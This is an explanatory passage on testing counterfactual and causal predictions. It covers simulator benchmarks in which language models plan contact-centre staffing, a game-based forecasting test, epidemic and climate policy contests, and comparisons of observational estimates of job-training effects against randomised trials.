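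The study also has few alternative models of what cutting emissions costs. If those costs could be much higher than its models allow, the study understates the regret from cutting too fast. It fixes its policies at the start, whereas a real government could speed up or slow down its cuts as it learned which models were wrong.

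## Simulating the same situation with and without the intervention

An analyst with a simulator can run the same situation twice, once with the intervention and once without it, which no school or hospital can do. The analyst can then see both potential outcomes, at least for the simulated cases.

Analysts first *calibrate* the simulator, which means choosing its numbers so that it reproduces some past records, and *validate* it on other records that they had set aside. Next they fix the random draws. In a simulated contact centre, where staff answer customers' calls, these include when each customer rings and how long that customer will hold before hanging up. The analysts then run the simulator on the same draws with and without the plan, and average the differences:

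effect = average over draws of [Y(plan, draw) - Y(no change, draw)]

An invented example with three simulated weeks shows why the runs with and without the intervention should use the same random draws. The figures are the percentage of callers who hang up.

| Calls drawn | Current staffing | One more person each evening | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy week | 12.0 | 11.4 | -0.6 |
| Average week | 9.5 | 9.0 | -0.5 |
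| Quiet week | 7.0 | 6.6 | -0.4 |

The extra person lowers the rate by half a point. An analyst who drew new calls for every run might compare a quiet week under current staffing with a busy week under the new roster, and conclude that the hire raised the rate by 4.4 points. Averaging over thousands of weeks would also remove this noise, but using the same calls for both rosters removes most of it with far fewer runs. Neither method corrects errors in the simulator, because these affect every run.

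Validation finds only some of those errors. Held-back records describe what happened under past decisions, so they test the run without the intervention. If nobody has tried the intervention, no record can test the run with it, and the difference between the two runs depends on assumptions put in by hand.

### A simulator built from old phone calls

In July 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it was replacing 45 customer service jobs with an AI voice bot. The staff union reported that call volumes then rose, and the bank reversed its decision in August. *RehearsalBench* (Siddiqui and Perera, 2026) describes this case and tests whether language models can predict the effects of such changes. It was published in November by a researcher at a company called Afterflow and an independent contributor.

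Siddiqui and Perera calibrated their simulator on one bank's call records from January to June 1999. They estimated how often each type of call arrived in each hour, how long staff took to handle it, how long callers would wait, and how often people rang again. They then gave the simulator the call times and staff numbers for July to December, and it reproduced the overall outcomes in the records. It did the same for a different bank's loan line from 2001 to 2003. How the banks assigned calls to staff varied too much over time to fix at one value, so the simulator draws it from a range.

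A simulator of this kind can work out what extra staff, longer opening hours or a different assignment of calls would do, because these change only how a centre serves its callers. The other five kinds of intervention in RehearsalBench also change the calls or the callers' patience. The old call records contain no AI voice agents, so Siddiqui and Perera assumed that one would resolve between 14% and 36% of calls by itself (a range based on a Gartner customer survey), add up to 90 seconds to the calls it fails to resolve, and change the chance that a customer rings again. They also assumed, based on a published study, that AI assistance for staff shortens calls by up to 13%, and they chose wide ranges for anything that nobody had measured. The successful validation is good evidence that the simulator models queues correctly, but it did not test these assumptions.

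### Good forecasts and good plans

Ten language models each made two attempts at managing 14 fictional banks generated by the simulator. Each model read 26 weeks of management reports, the staff roster, a list of costs, and statements from departments such as Finance. Before choosing a plan, it could buy further evidence, including a simulated pilot at $15,000 for every two weeks. In a fresh conversation, it then forecast the effects of a list of interventions that was the same for every model, so that its choice of plan could not make the forecasting easier.

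*Decision value* is a plan's gain over making no change, as a percentage of the cost of making no change. That cost includes the amounts the bank assigns to repeat calls and to customers who give up. The researchers ran each plan on 200 sequences of calls, each lasting 13 weeks, in three simulated versions of the bank, built on assumptions more or less favourable to automation. A plan that broke the bank's minimum service standard in any version scored zero.

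They scored forecasts by their 80% intervals. Each forecast gets penalty points for the width of its interval, plus ten times the distance by which the interval misses. *Forecast improvement* is the percentage reduction in penalties compared with a baseline that predicts an effect of exactly zero. Nine models completed enough runs for a ranking:

| Model | Decision value (%) | Forecast improvement (%) |
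|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8 | 77 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 6.7 | 74 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.5 | 74 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5 to 7 | 71 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5 to 7 | 62 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.3 | 62 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 5.3 | 55 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.7 | 59 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0 | 53 |

One of Astra's best plans was for a bank where Finance wanted to cut the payroll by 10%. Astra found in the reports that nearly 16,000 weekday calls between 9 p.m. and midnight had reached a recorded announcement because nobody was on duty. It declined to promise the cut and moved existing staff hours to the evenings and the morning peaks. This gained $156,683 over the 13 weeks, $17,131 more than the best of the 540 plans that a conventional search tried in the simulator. Astra beat the search in half of its runs.

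Luna and Haiku forecast about equally well, but Haiku's plans were worth at least 5% of costs and Luna's were worth 0.7%. In 43% of Luna's runs, its plan cost more than changing nothing. Luna typically made five changes per plan, whereas Astra made 46, mostly small adjustments to the roster. Haiku chose good plans but forecast their results badly. Its predictions of the share of callers who would hang up were off by 2.2 percentage points, compared with 0.3 for the leading models. Across the whole table, better forecasters tended to choose better plans, but the results for Luna and Haiku show that forecasting skill is an imperfect guide to planning skill.

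The models were also poor at recognising when to do nothing. At two of the banks, no available plan reliably beat current operations, yet no model explicitly recommended keeping operations as they were. Gemini Flash left operations unchanged in three of its four runs at those banks, but it did the same in 75% of its runs overall, including many where a change would have helped.

The forecast improvements look larger than they should because the baseline is so weak. If an intervention's true effect is 1 unit, the baseline gets 10 penalty points and an interval from -1 to 1 gets 2. That is an 80% improvement, even though the interval doesn't show whether the intervention helps or hurts. However, on average across runs, every model got the direction of every effect right, including some that are not obvious. For example, coaching causes more callers to hang up because it takes staff off the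 phones.

They did worse on size. All of them overstated the same three effects:

| Effect | Range of the models' average forecasts | In the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds saved per call by AI assistance | 9.0 to 12.6 | 8.6 |
| Seconds of waiting saved by offering callbacks | 1.1 to 5.4 | 0.2 |
| Percentage points added to repeat contacts by a voice agent | 0.46 to 0.58 | 0.10 |

Siddiqui and Perera suggest that the models may have believed exaggerated vendor claims, which the researchers had included in the material. They haven't tested this, and they point out that it explains an overstated benefit better than an overstated drawback such as repeat contacts. The error about the voice agent may have another explanation, because the researchers assumed how much the agent changes a customer's chance of ringing again. The models were wrong about the simulator by a factor of five, but whether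 they would be wrong about a real bank depends on how often real customers ring back after talking to a bot. The Commonwealth Bank's experience suggests that they may do so often, although a single case with no comparison group cannot settle it. Outsiders cannot examine the assumption closely, because the researchers are keeping the simulator and the banks private to protect future tests.

### Thirty-three real changes

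Siddiqui and Perera tested whether the forecasting ranking holds outside the simulator by giving 12 models information from before 33 real changes and asking them to forecast the effects. Sixteen of the changes were open-source software teams adopting AI coding tools, nine were at government contact centres, six came from randomised workplace trials and two were at the American bank.

The models might already have known what happened, so the researchers disguised the cases by removing names, shifting or hiding dates and, in most cases, rescaling the numbers. An early check had shown that this was necessary, because at least one model identified the source of 37 of the 38 candidate changes. The researchers later asked each model about the outcomes themselves, mixing in questions about changes that had never taken place. They excluded 29 model-change pairs in which the model seemed to know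 the result.

The models' ranking on the real changes closely matched their ranking in the simulator, with a rank correlation of 0.92 (95% interval 0.50 to 0.92), where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The simulator ranking picked the better real-world forecaster in 89% of pairs of models, compared with 67% for ranking by price. The agreement is less certain than the 0.92 correlation suggests, because leaving out just the two changes at the American bank lowers it to 0.73, and the evidence that the models differed at all on the real changes was modest (p = 0.07). The researchers fixed their criteria for agreement before running the benchmark but settled the final set of 33 changes after seeing its results. Models with well-judged intervals in one setting also tended to have them in the other, so part of the agreement may reflect how well the models judge their own uncertainty.

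Only the six trials have a control group. For the other 27 changes, the "effect" is the difference between the periods before and after the change, which includes the effects of anything else that changed in the meantime. A model can forecast that difference well by anticipating a seasonal fall in calls. The comparison therefore mostly tests how well the models forecast what followed a change, and only partly how well they forecast what the change caused.

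No one put a model's plan into practice, so the decision values of 5% to 7% are results about simulated banks only. Siddiqui and Perera state that the comparison does not estimate the value of implementing a recommended plan in a real centre, and that estimating it will require evaluating plans in operating centres.

### A game as the whole world

Forecasting tests can avoid doubtful assumptions about the real world by using a simulated world defined entirely by its rules. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) does this with Freeciv, the strategy game mentioned earlier. A forecaster reads a report on a game at turn 60, with tables of each civilisation's cities, treasury and technologies, and predicts the game's state between 30 and 210 turns later. To test causal forecasts, the researchers alter a copy of the game and play it forward. This gives the right answer about P(Y |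 do(X)), which conditional prediction markets fail to estimate.

Lee and colleagues have tried two changes so far: switching a civilisation's government to a republic and adding 500 gold to its treasury. All nine models compared had a small positive score on the paper's measure of "intervention gain". The researchers also checked whether models were just reacting to the word "if". When they gave Claude Opus 4.5 a condition that changed nothing, its Brier score barely moved, from 0.169 to 0.165, but with the republic condition it rose to 0.360. This suggests the model responded to the content of the condition, though responding to a change is easier than predicting its effect correctly.

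Lee and colleagues call this part of the benchmark a demonstration rather than a fully powered test. Some of the noise comes from the game. A change at turn 60 alters which battles take place, so even if both copies start from the same random draws, the draws soon apply to different events. The researchers propose replaying each starting position many times and scoring forecasts against how often the forecast event occurs.

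A simulated bank is useful to a manager only if it resembles a real one, whereas a game such as Freeciv only has to follow its own rules. However, Freeciv cannot test what a model knows about tutoring or voice agents. Across 30 models, scores on its ordinary forecasting questions had a rank correlation of 0.43 with scores on real-world ones. Nobody has shown a similar correlation for its causal questions.

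### Prescribing restrictions in an epidemic

The Pandemic Response Challenge, the best-known contest for AI-designed policy, also used a model to grade the entries. The XPRIZE Foundation and the technology company Cognizant ran it from late 2020 to early 2021, with $500,000 in prizes. In the first phase, teams predicted Covid-19 cases in more than 200 countries and regions, and the organisers compared the predictions with the cases that followed. In the second, teams built programs that prescribed schedules of measures such as school closures, travel limits and testing, and that balanced infections against the cost of the restrictions.

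The organisers checked the contest's forecasts against real outcomes, but they could not do the same for these schedules because governments were not following them. Instead, they used a standard predictor to estimate how many cases each schedule would lead to, and scored the schedules on those estimates and on the cost of the measures. Judges also assessed the entries.

That predictor was trained on data from places where governments tightened restrictions because cases were rising, which can make restrictions look harmful. Its designers therefore built it so that a stricter measure could only lower predicted transmission. This assumption is sensible, but the contest could not test it. The size of each measure's effect was also just as uncertain as in the studies of overlapping restrictions described earlier. The winner's curse applies here too, because a program searching for the best schedule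 could choose one that scored well only because of the predictor's errors.

Five years later, *Toward World Models for Epidemiology* (Memon, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model to propose restrictions and another to simulate what follows. The second serves as a *world model*, a learned simulator that represents how a situation changes in response to actions. It is Llama 2, an older language model that the researchers trained further on Covid-19 data from the 50 American states. It takes a state's recent figures and a proposed set of 13 policy settings, and predicts whether hospitalisations will rise or fall the following week. The researchers simulated six weeks, starting on 5 September 2022.

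Simulated hospitalisations fell by 46.5% when GPT-4o-mini chose the restrictions and by 39.1% when Qwen-7B, a small open model, chose them. Qwen-7B's reduction grew to 48.7% after the researchers repeatedly revised its instructions based on the simulated results. Hospitalisations fell by 37.1% under the states' actual policies, so most of the improvement would have happened anyway. GPT-4o-mini's policies ended with roughly 15% fewer hospitalisations than the states' policies.

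Even that figure is doubtful. Memon and colleagues describe the 37.1% as "observed", and if this means the fall in the hospital records, they are comparing a simulated run with the real world. Any error in the simulator's forecast would then count as an effect of the policy. A paired comparison would also run the world model under the states' actual policies. Another problem is that the same world model was used to guide the revisions to the instructions and evaluate the result. The reported results, unlike the XPRIZE scores, also don't penalize restrictions, so a policy of maximum severity might have done even better.

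Memon and colleagues write that "forecast skill is not the same as policy usefulness", and they list tests of counterfactual validity among the work still to be done. They also give an example of how behaviour can undermine a simulated policy. In a national study in Kenya, 12% of people said that they did not wear masks, but direct observation found that nearly 90% did not. A simulator that relied on the survey would assume about eight times as many mask wearers as there were, and would attribute to a mask rule an effect it could not have had.

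### When the simulator marks the answers

Simulators now also supply correct answers for testing language models' advice. In November 2026 UNESCO and University College London published *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, a report that tested up to 33 models. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), in one task the models had to judge whether two climate policies together would achieve more than, less than or the same as their separate effects. The models averaged 33.8%. Random guessing among three answers would score 33.3%, as Kitson (2026) notes in *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged*.

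The question is hard because real climate plans nearly always combine policies, and policies can overlap or reinforce each other. Suppose coal plants emit 15 units of carbon a year, and a carbon tax alone would remove 10 units while a ban on older plants alone would remove 12. Together they can remove at most 15 units, not 22. Electric cars and clean power stations reinforce each other, because an electric car saves more carbon when its electricity is clean. Das (2026) reports in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* that the models handled single policies relatively well. They therefore struggled mainly with the interactions.

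The right answers came from En-ROADS, a simulator of how policies and technologies affect energy, emissions and warming. Kitson reports that the researchers checked 656 policy questions against it. A model therefore scored well by agreeing with En-ROADS. Nobody has observed what happens in the world under each policy alone and under both together. In cases like the coal example, the simulator is almost certainly right because the answer follows from arithmetic. In other cases, the answer depends on how the simulator is built, as it did for the combined effect of two Covid-19 restrictions in the earlier example.

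Models that understood the policies but held a different view of the energy system would probably still have agreed with En-ROADS on the easy cases and scored above a third. The average score was near chance, which suggests that most of the models had no useful grasp of how the policies interact, although a few may have done better. Kitson quotes Maria Perez-Ortiz, the senior researcher at University College London, who urges caution when people move from asking AI for facts about the climate to asking it which policies to adopt.

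An AI system may do better if it can run the simulator itself instead of guessing the result. *GCAM-Gym* (2026) lets seven systems, including language models, conventional optimisers and fixed rules, search for a global carbon price path in GCAM, an established model of energy, land, water and climate. With access to GCAM, the systems don't have to work out how these areas interact on their own. However, the benchmark can't test whether GCAM models those interactions correctly, because it compares the policies using outcomes that GCAM also calculates.

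### Conditions for trusting a simulated policy

These problems are more acute in simulations of human communities, because the simulated people are themselves language models. Their behaviour can seem realistic, but *From Plausible to Causal* (Goyal, Chandrasekharan and colleagues, 2026) argues that realism is only a necessary first step towards showing what an intervention would cause. It proposes running each simulated discussion with and without the intervention, and stating exactly what the comparison means.

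Its example is a bot that replies calmly to the first rude message in an online discussion. Out of 1,000 simulated discussions, 300 turn into severe harassment without the bot and 80 do with it. If the bot never makes a discussion worse, then 80 turn nasty either way, 220 do so only without the bot, and 700 stay civil regardless. Two different questions now have different answers:

- Among the 300 discussions that turned nasty without the bot, it would have prevented 220, or 73%. A moderator reviewing an incident needs this figure, which the paper calls the *probability of necessary causation*.
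- Among the 920 that stayed civil with the bot, 220 would have turned nasty without it, or 24%. This is the *probability of sufficient causation*, and it tells a platform's designers how much of the general civility they owe to the bot.

The simple formulas assume that the bot never does harm, but some users may find it patronising. Suppose 30 discussions turn nasty only because of the bot, 50 turn nasty with or without it, and 250 turn nasty only without it. The totals are still 300 without the bot and 80 with it, but the bot now prevents 83% of the bad outcomes while causing some new ones. Goyal and colleagues note that the simple formulas become lower bounds in such cases, and they recommend looking at how effects vary between discussions. This requires running each discussion many times, because two runs with language models can differ by chance even when nothing has changed.

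All of these percentages describe the simulated community, and Goyal and colleagues want researchers to write "in simulation" before each one. They consider a simulator good enough for a decision only if its rates with and without the intervention are close to the real ones. They propose testing this against real interventions whose effects researchers have already estimated, such as bans and explanations for removed posts. Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *GPS-Bench* that the validity of policy simulations is hard to establish when nobody compares the simulated behaviour with observed outcomes. Their benchmark uses legislative records, lobbying disclosures and company filings to make such comparisons possible.

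Other researchers want simulations to meet conditions besides accuracy. They would require the simulated population to participate and someone to be accountable for how the results are used. They also object to treating simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical output. These demands are reasonable for a government that means to act on a simulation, but they seem excessive for a manager trying out rosters, where the simulated callers are little more than arrival times and waiting limits.

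Supporters of simulation often propose more modest uses. *WhatIf* (Li, Shirado and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets policymakers intervene in an unfolding simulation, inspect what individual agents do and compare the branches. The system is meant to help people reason about a plan, and a simulation can reveal a consequence nobody had thought of even if its numbers are wrong. Siddiqui and Perera recommend using simulation to screen AI tools before deployment. Their main evaluation of 280 runs cost $1,202 in model fees, far less than disrupting a single real contact centre would cost.

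A simulator can be useful for screening plans without being very accurate. Suppose that 10 of 100 proposed plans would work, and that a simulator predicts success for 8 of those and for 27 of the 90 that would fail. If a company tested only those 35 plans, about 23% of its trials would succeed, compared with 10% if it chose plans at random, but it would miss two of the plans that would work.

The calculation fails if the simulator's errors have a common cause. If it underestimates how often customers ring back after talking to a bot, it will approve nearly every voice agent, and the approved plans may be no better than the rest. A company can discover this only by trying some of the plans. It should include a few that the simulator rejected, or it will never learn which good ones it is missing.

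## Checking statistical counterfactuals against randomised trials

When somebody has already tried a programme in a randomised trial, researchers can use the result to test methods that work without one. They call this a *within-study comparison*. They take the people who received the programme, ignore the trial's control group, and use outside records to estimate how those people would have fared without it. Then they compare the estimate with what happened to the control group. The treated people are the same in both calculations, so their own outcomes cancel out:

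error = estimated effect - trial's effect = control group's average - predicted average without the programme

Suppose trainees earn $30,000 a year after the programme, the control group earns $24,000, and a model predicts that the trainees would have earned $23,000 without training. The estimated effect is $6,000 from the trial and $7,000 from the model, so the model's error is $1,000. Some of that error may be due to chance, because the control group is only a sample.

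### LaLonde's test

The economist Robert LaLonde published the best-known comparison of this kind in 1986. The National Supported Work programme had offered up to 12 months of training to Americans with very poor job prospects, and its evaluators had assigned people at random to the programme or to a control group. LaLonde replaced the control group with people from two national surveys and applied the statistical adjustments that economists used at the time. The men in the programme had earned about $3,000 on average in 1975, compared with about $14,000 for the men in one survey and $19,000 for those in the other.

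*Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2025) reports that, with the trial's control group, every adjustment gave nearly the same estimate, an earnings gain of around $886 for men and $851 for women. With comparison groups drawn from surveys, the estimates varied widely and were often large and negative, which would mean that training had cut people's earnings. A model's fit to the data was little help in identifying which estimates were close to the trial's. LaLonde warned policymakers that such evaluations could contain "large and unknown biases".

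Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reached a much more hopeful conclusion in 1999 using LaLonde's data on men. They kept only men whose 1974 earnings were known and discarded survey respondents who did not resemble the trainees. In the trial, training raised earnings for this subset by $1,794, and Dehejia and Wahba's estimates were close to that figure.

Matching one trial's result is weak evidence for a method, because a researcher who already knows the answer can try many reasonable calculations, and some will come close by luck. A *placebo test* estimates an effect that has to be zero. For example, training that took place after 1975 cannot have changed earnings in 1975. If a method shows an effect anyway, the trainees must have differed from the comparison group in some way that the method did not adjust for. Researchers can run this test even where there has never been a trial.

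Imbens and Xu (2024), in *LaLonde (1986) after Nearly Four Decades*, an earlier and longer version of their paper, applied a range of modern methods to the same data. After they ensured that the groups overlapped, the methods produced similar estimates, but these often differed from the trial's result, and the data failed the placebo tests. Data on lottery players passed the tests; chance had played a large part in who won. Imbens and Xu conclude that methods without randomisation can sometimes reproduce a trial's result, and that researchers are now better at telling when. Passing a placebo test does not prove that an estimate is correct, because people who enrol because they have just lost a job may have had normal earnings in earlier years.

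### Thirty-seven trials and 327 million taxpayers

Comparing a method's estimate with one trial gives one error, which is weak evidence of how large the method's errors usually are. *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins* (Chetty, Fogel and colleagues, November 2026) used 37 trials of American training and employment programmes, conducted between 2000 and 2019. It also used tax records for everyone who was an adult in the United States at some point from 1999 to 2025, a total of 327 million people.

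For each trial, they trained boosted decision trees on people who had not taken part but were of similar age to the participants and came from the same counties. They then used the trees to predict what the participants would have earned without the programme. The inputs included each person's age, sex, family circumstances, five years of earnings, the industries they had worked in and the characteristics of their neighbourhood. A second model estimated each person's chance of joining, and the researchers combined the two models in a doubly robust estimate. Neither model used data from the trials' control groups.

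The paper begins with three programmes. The figures are average gains in annual earnings two to five years after enrolment.

| Programme | Trial | Tax-record model |
|---|---|---|
| Year Up United: classes and an internship for disadvantaged young adults | $9,627 | $10,116 |
| Per Scholas: a 15-week computing course for unemployed and underemployed adults | $8,747 | $8,497 |
| Los Angeles Paid Work Experience: subsidised jobs for people on welfare | $2,004 | $1,913 |

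The lost-job problem does appear in these data. The model overpredicted what adults would earn in the year they enrolled, because their earlier records did not show that they were about to lose work. But the setback was usually temporary, and in later years the predictions were close to the control groups' actual earnings.

Across all 37 trials, the two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.93. The typical gap between them (the root mean square, which gives extra weight to large gaps) was $2,333. Part of this was chance variation in the control groups, typically $1,366, and in the model's predictions, typically $795. Removing both leaves the typical bias:

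√(2,333² - 1,366² - 795²) ≈ $1,717

The bias is real, since a test rejected the hypothesis that it was zero in every trial (p < 0.001). But the trials had errors too, typically $2,126, because their samples were small. Chetty and colleagues put the total error of their method, including chance, at $2,073, assuming that an evaluation without a control group would include more participants than a trial does. With the same participants as the trials, the error was $2,257. Either way, the method was about as accurate as the trials. However, adding participants would reduce a trial's error but not the bias in the tax-record study.

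The researchers reproduced LaLonde's approach with a survey-sized comparison group and found a typical bias of $4,485 across the same trials. The new method's typical bias was about 60% lower. The next table shows the typical bias when both kinds of model used the large, better-matched comparison group.

| Information about each person | Linear regression | Boosted trees, doubly robust |
|---|---|---|
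| Roughly what LaLonde had | $3,746 | $3,279 |
| Full set from the tax records | $2,698 | $1,717 |

Better information and a more flexible model each reduced the bias, and together they reduced it most. Work history was the most useful information, with a typical bias of $3,822 when used alone, compared with $10,603 for demographic facts alone. The flexible model also needed a lot of data. When the researchers trained it on samples about as small as a trial's control group, its bias was $3,407, roughly twice its bias when trained on the whole population.

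### An interval for a programme that has no trial

Sensitivity analysis leaves the analyst to judge how much hidden confounding is plausible. A collection of trials provides a measurement. If the bias in a new programme comes from the same distribution as the biases in the 37 trials, an analyst can add it to the usual margin of error:

interval = estimate ± 1.96 × √(typical bias² + standard error²)

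Suppose the model estimates that a new training programme raises earnings by $6,000, with a standard error of $800. The ordinary 95% interval runs from about $4,400 to $7,600. Allowing for a typical bias of $1,717 widens it to about $2,300 to $9,700. The programme still appears to work, but its benefit is much less certain. Ten times as many participants would narrow the wider interval only slightly, to about $2,600 to $9,400, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from bias.

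Choosing between two programmes is harder, because both estimates may be biased. If the biases are unrelated and both standard errors are $800, the estimates must differ by about $5,250 before the analyst can be confident which programme is better. Differences that large occur in job training, where the true effects in the 37 trials had a standard deviation of about $5,700. A funder could therefore use the method to separate very good programmes from poor ones, but not to rank several good ones.

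The method's weak point is its assumption that the new programme's bias resembles that of the old ones. When Chetty and colleagues left out the trials of welfare-to-work schemes and subsidised jobs, the estimated bias fell to zero. They infer that $1,717 is probably too pessimistic for ordinary training programmes. By the same reasoning, it is too optimistic for the kinds they left out, whose typical bias must have been above the average for the whole set. *Policies to Increase Economic Mobility*, a set of lecture slides from June (Chetty 2026), gives an error of $1,272 for an earlier version of the study that covered programmes in 13 cities. That version used a simpler matching method and a slightly different period, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but the difference is another reason not to treat $1,717 as a constant.

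If the assumption holds, the method can be used to estimate effects for particular sites and years, which an old trial can't provide. The estimated effect of Year Up United rose from $5,198 for people who enrolled in 2007 to $12,000 for those who enrolled in 2017, then fell to $9,077 by 2022. In one city it more than tripled between 2007 and 2022, while in another it did not change. The programme's 2013–14 trial gives a single average for nine sites, whose true effects had a standard deviation of $7,000. Chetty and colleagues calculate that an estimate for a particular site and year is usually a better guide than that average when the site's true effect differs from the average by more than $1,872. This seems right when cities differ as much as these do. The rise over time is harder to interpret, because some of it could be bias if the programme attracted more motivated applicants as its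 reputation grew. A trial from 2013–14 would not reveal that bias.

Raj Chetty also has an interest in the outcome. He leads Opportunity Capital, which builds on these methods to invest in training programmes, as he and his colleagues disclose. Other organisations ran the trials, which limits how much that interest could have influenced the comparison. But Chetty and his colleagues chose which trials to include and how to analyse them. Outsiders cannot easily repeat the work because the tax records are in a secure Census Bureau environment.

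### How far job training generalises

Job training is an unusually favourable case for estimating effects without a randomised trial. Past earnings predict future earnings well and influence who signs up, and the tax authority records them for nearly everyone. Each programme also enrols few people, which leaves plenty of similar people to compare them with. A school system with years of test scores might be in a similar position in estimating how tutoring affects test scores. It would have no such history for graduation, which happens only once per student.

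Bernard, Bryan and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Should We Trust Observational Estimates?*, obtained far worse results from 44 trials in developing countries. They chose trials in which some people did not follow their assignment, because such trials allow both a randomised comparison and a non-randomised one. Suppose researchers offer savings accounts to 100 families and half of them open one. The families with an offer end up 5 points better off, on average, than the control group. If an offer does nothing for a family that turns it down, the accounts must have helped the families that opened them by 10 points on average. A researcher who ignores the control group and compares the families that opened accounts with those that declined, adjusting for their recorded differences, might find a gap of 14 points, which would be a bias of 4 points.

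Bernard and colleagues automated the adjustments so that nobody could tune them, even unintentionally, to match a trial. Their best method was of the same general type as the tax-record study's. They measured effects in standard deviations of the outcome because the trials had such different aims. The average bias was close to zero, at -0.047, but its standard deviation across studies was 0.161. A particular estimate could therefore be well above or below the true effect, and an analyst might not know which.

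Because the biases vary so much, even an observational study with unlimited data has a margin of error of about 0.32 standard deviations. In many fields, including health, an effect of 0.2 counts as large, so such a study would usually fail to detect the effect of a programme well worth funding. A randomised trial would be more precise with just 148 participants if everyone complied, or with about 2,400 if only a quarter took up the offer.

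Ordinary 95% intervals contained the trial's estimate only 70% of the time, whereas the widened ones contained it 94% of the time. But widening the intervals also reduced the share of observational estimates that differed significantly from zero, from 23% to 4.2%. Bernard and colleagues conclude that, on current evidence, observational studies are uninformative about many programmes that have important effects. They see more trials as the remedy, partly because each one also improves the estimate of bias for studies without a trial.

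The two studies are compatible, because Bernard and colleagues had only the trials' own survey data, without long histories, and the tax-record model also did much worse when its training sample was that small. The size of the effects also matters. For the subsidised jobs in Los Angeles, the tax-record model's estimate was only $91 from the trial's. Without the trial, though, an analyst would have had only the model's widened interval, from a loss of about $1,700 to a gain of about $5,500, and could not have told whether the programme helped.

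A huge dataset does not remove bias if it lacks the facts that determined who got the treatment. Chetty and colleagues point to a study of Facebook advertising in which flexible models remained badly biased because the researchers could not see the bidding data that determined who saw each advertisement. Hospital records may have the same gap if doctors choose treatments based partly on what they notice at the bedside. To use the method for sepsis or tutoring, an analyst would first need a set of trials in that field, as Chetty and colleagues say of any new domain.

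### Scoring the recommendation itself

All of these comparisons score estimates of effects, but a method with small errors can still recommend the wrong action. Gechter, Samii and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Ex Ante Counterfactual Predictions Using Ex Post Causal Inference*, score the choices. Each method recommends whom to treat in a new place, using trials from elsewhere and local data on untreated people. A later trial in that place then shows how good the recommendations were. To compare policies A and B, where a policy equals 1 for people it would treat and 0 for everyone else, they calculate:

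difference in value = E[(policy A(X) - policy B(X)) × (effect - cost)]

The first bracket is zero for anyone whom both policies would treat, or neither would, so only people whom exactly one policy would treat contribute to the difference. The researchers estimate this difference by applying inverse probability weighting to data from the later trial.

Researchers tested the methods on grants to families whose children attend school. Each method could use data from a Mexican trial and part of the control group in a Moroccan trial to choose which Moroccan children should be eligible. The researchers then scored these choices on the rest of the Moroccan trial. They valued an extra year of school at about $1,000, so a grant for a six-year-old cost the equivalent of 0.09 of a school year. If 98% of six-year-olds already attend, grants can raise attendance by at most 2 percentage points, but the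 government has to pay for every child who attends, so the grants cost more than the extra schooling is worth even though they raise attendance.

The simplest method assumed that the average effect for each age and sex would be the same in Morocco as in Mexico. After allowing for costs, it recommended grants for only 13% of children. Compared with offering grants to everyone, this lowered enrolment by 3.5 percentage points but raised the net value by 6.5 points.

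A random forest, which combines many decision trees, distinguished between children more finely, using details such as their schooling so far and whether they lived with their parents. It recommended more grants and raised enrolment by one point more than the simple method, but the extra cost outweighed the gain. The forest had safeguards against mistaking noise for a pattern, but some of the patterns it found may have been real in Mexico and absent in Morocco, a problem Gechter and colleagues call "contextual overfitting". Testing the forest on held-back data from Mexican children would not have revealed this.

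The other two methods modelled how families decide between school and work. A grant for attendance makes school cheaper relative to work, much as a fall in children's wages would, so a model can predict the grant's effect by comparing families who face different wages, even if none of them has had a grant. The more flexible model overstated the effects, and its recommendations were barely better than paying for everyone. The other, which used more rigid equations and allowed for families planning ahead, did about as well as the simple averages but selected rather different children.

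These results are preliminary and come from one pair of countries, out of seven settings for which the researchers had prepared data. They also depend on the value placed on a year of school. When the researchers ignored costs, the simple method recommended grants for 97% of children, which is almost the same as paying for everyone. The scoring method doesn't depend on how a policy was chosen, so it works the same way for an expert's advice as for a model's.

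## Checking language models' predicted effects against randomised trials

A language model can predict the effect of a programme from a written description, without any records of the people it would affect. Researchers get such predictions in two ways, and a randomised trial can check both. In a *simulation*, they have the model answer as many different people would, include the intervention in the prompts for some of them, and subtract:

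simulated effect = average simulated response with the intervention - average without it

In a *direct forecast*, they describe the trial and ask the model for the effect itself.

Simulations can look convincing because the simulated answers resemble real ones. *Statistical realism* is how closely they match the averages, spread and group differences of real responses. But realistic answers can still give the wrong effect, because errors in the two groups may cancel or add up:

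error in the effect = error with the intervention - error without it

Suppose a school runs a trial of a message that encourages students to sign up for tutoring, and two models simulate it.

| | Sign up without the message | Sign up with the message | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | 40% | 42% | 2 points |
| Model A | 55% | 57% | 2 points |
| Model B | 39% | 45% | 6 points |

Model A's percentages are 15 points too high in both groups, so the errors cancel in its predicted effect. Model B's percentages are much closer to the real ones, but its predicted effect is three times too large.

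### Realistic answers and inaccurate effects

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested whether more realistic simulations also estimate treatment effects more accurately. They used a trial with 59,508 participants in 62 countries, which compared no intervention with 11 psychological interventions about climate change, such as reading about the scientific consensus or writing a letter to future generations. The outcomes were belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and action, measured by how many trees (up to eight) a participant got planted by working on a task. Li and Ji put all three on a scale from 0 to 100.

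Li and Ji had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku simulate every participant. Each prompt contained a real person's profile, including age, country, education, household appliances and politics. Prompts for people in the intervention groups also contained the text of the intervention. Li and Ji compared the models with two simple regressions fitted to human responses.

| Average error, in points | Language models | Regressions |
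|---|---|---|
| One person's response | 24.3 to 26.1 | 23.0 to 23.7 |
| Effect of an intervention | 8.7 to 9.4 | 4.3 to 4.4 |

The language models were nearly as realistic as the regressions but had twice the error on effects. The regressions had the advantage of learning from human answers. Chance also contributes to the errors in the second row, because each country had only about 80 participants per condition on average. Chance probably doesn't explain the gap between the two kinds of model, since Li and Ji checked both against the same trial results.

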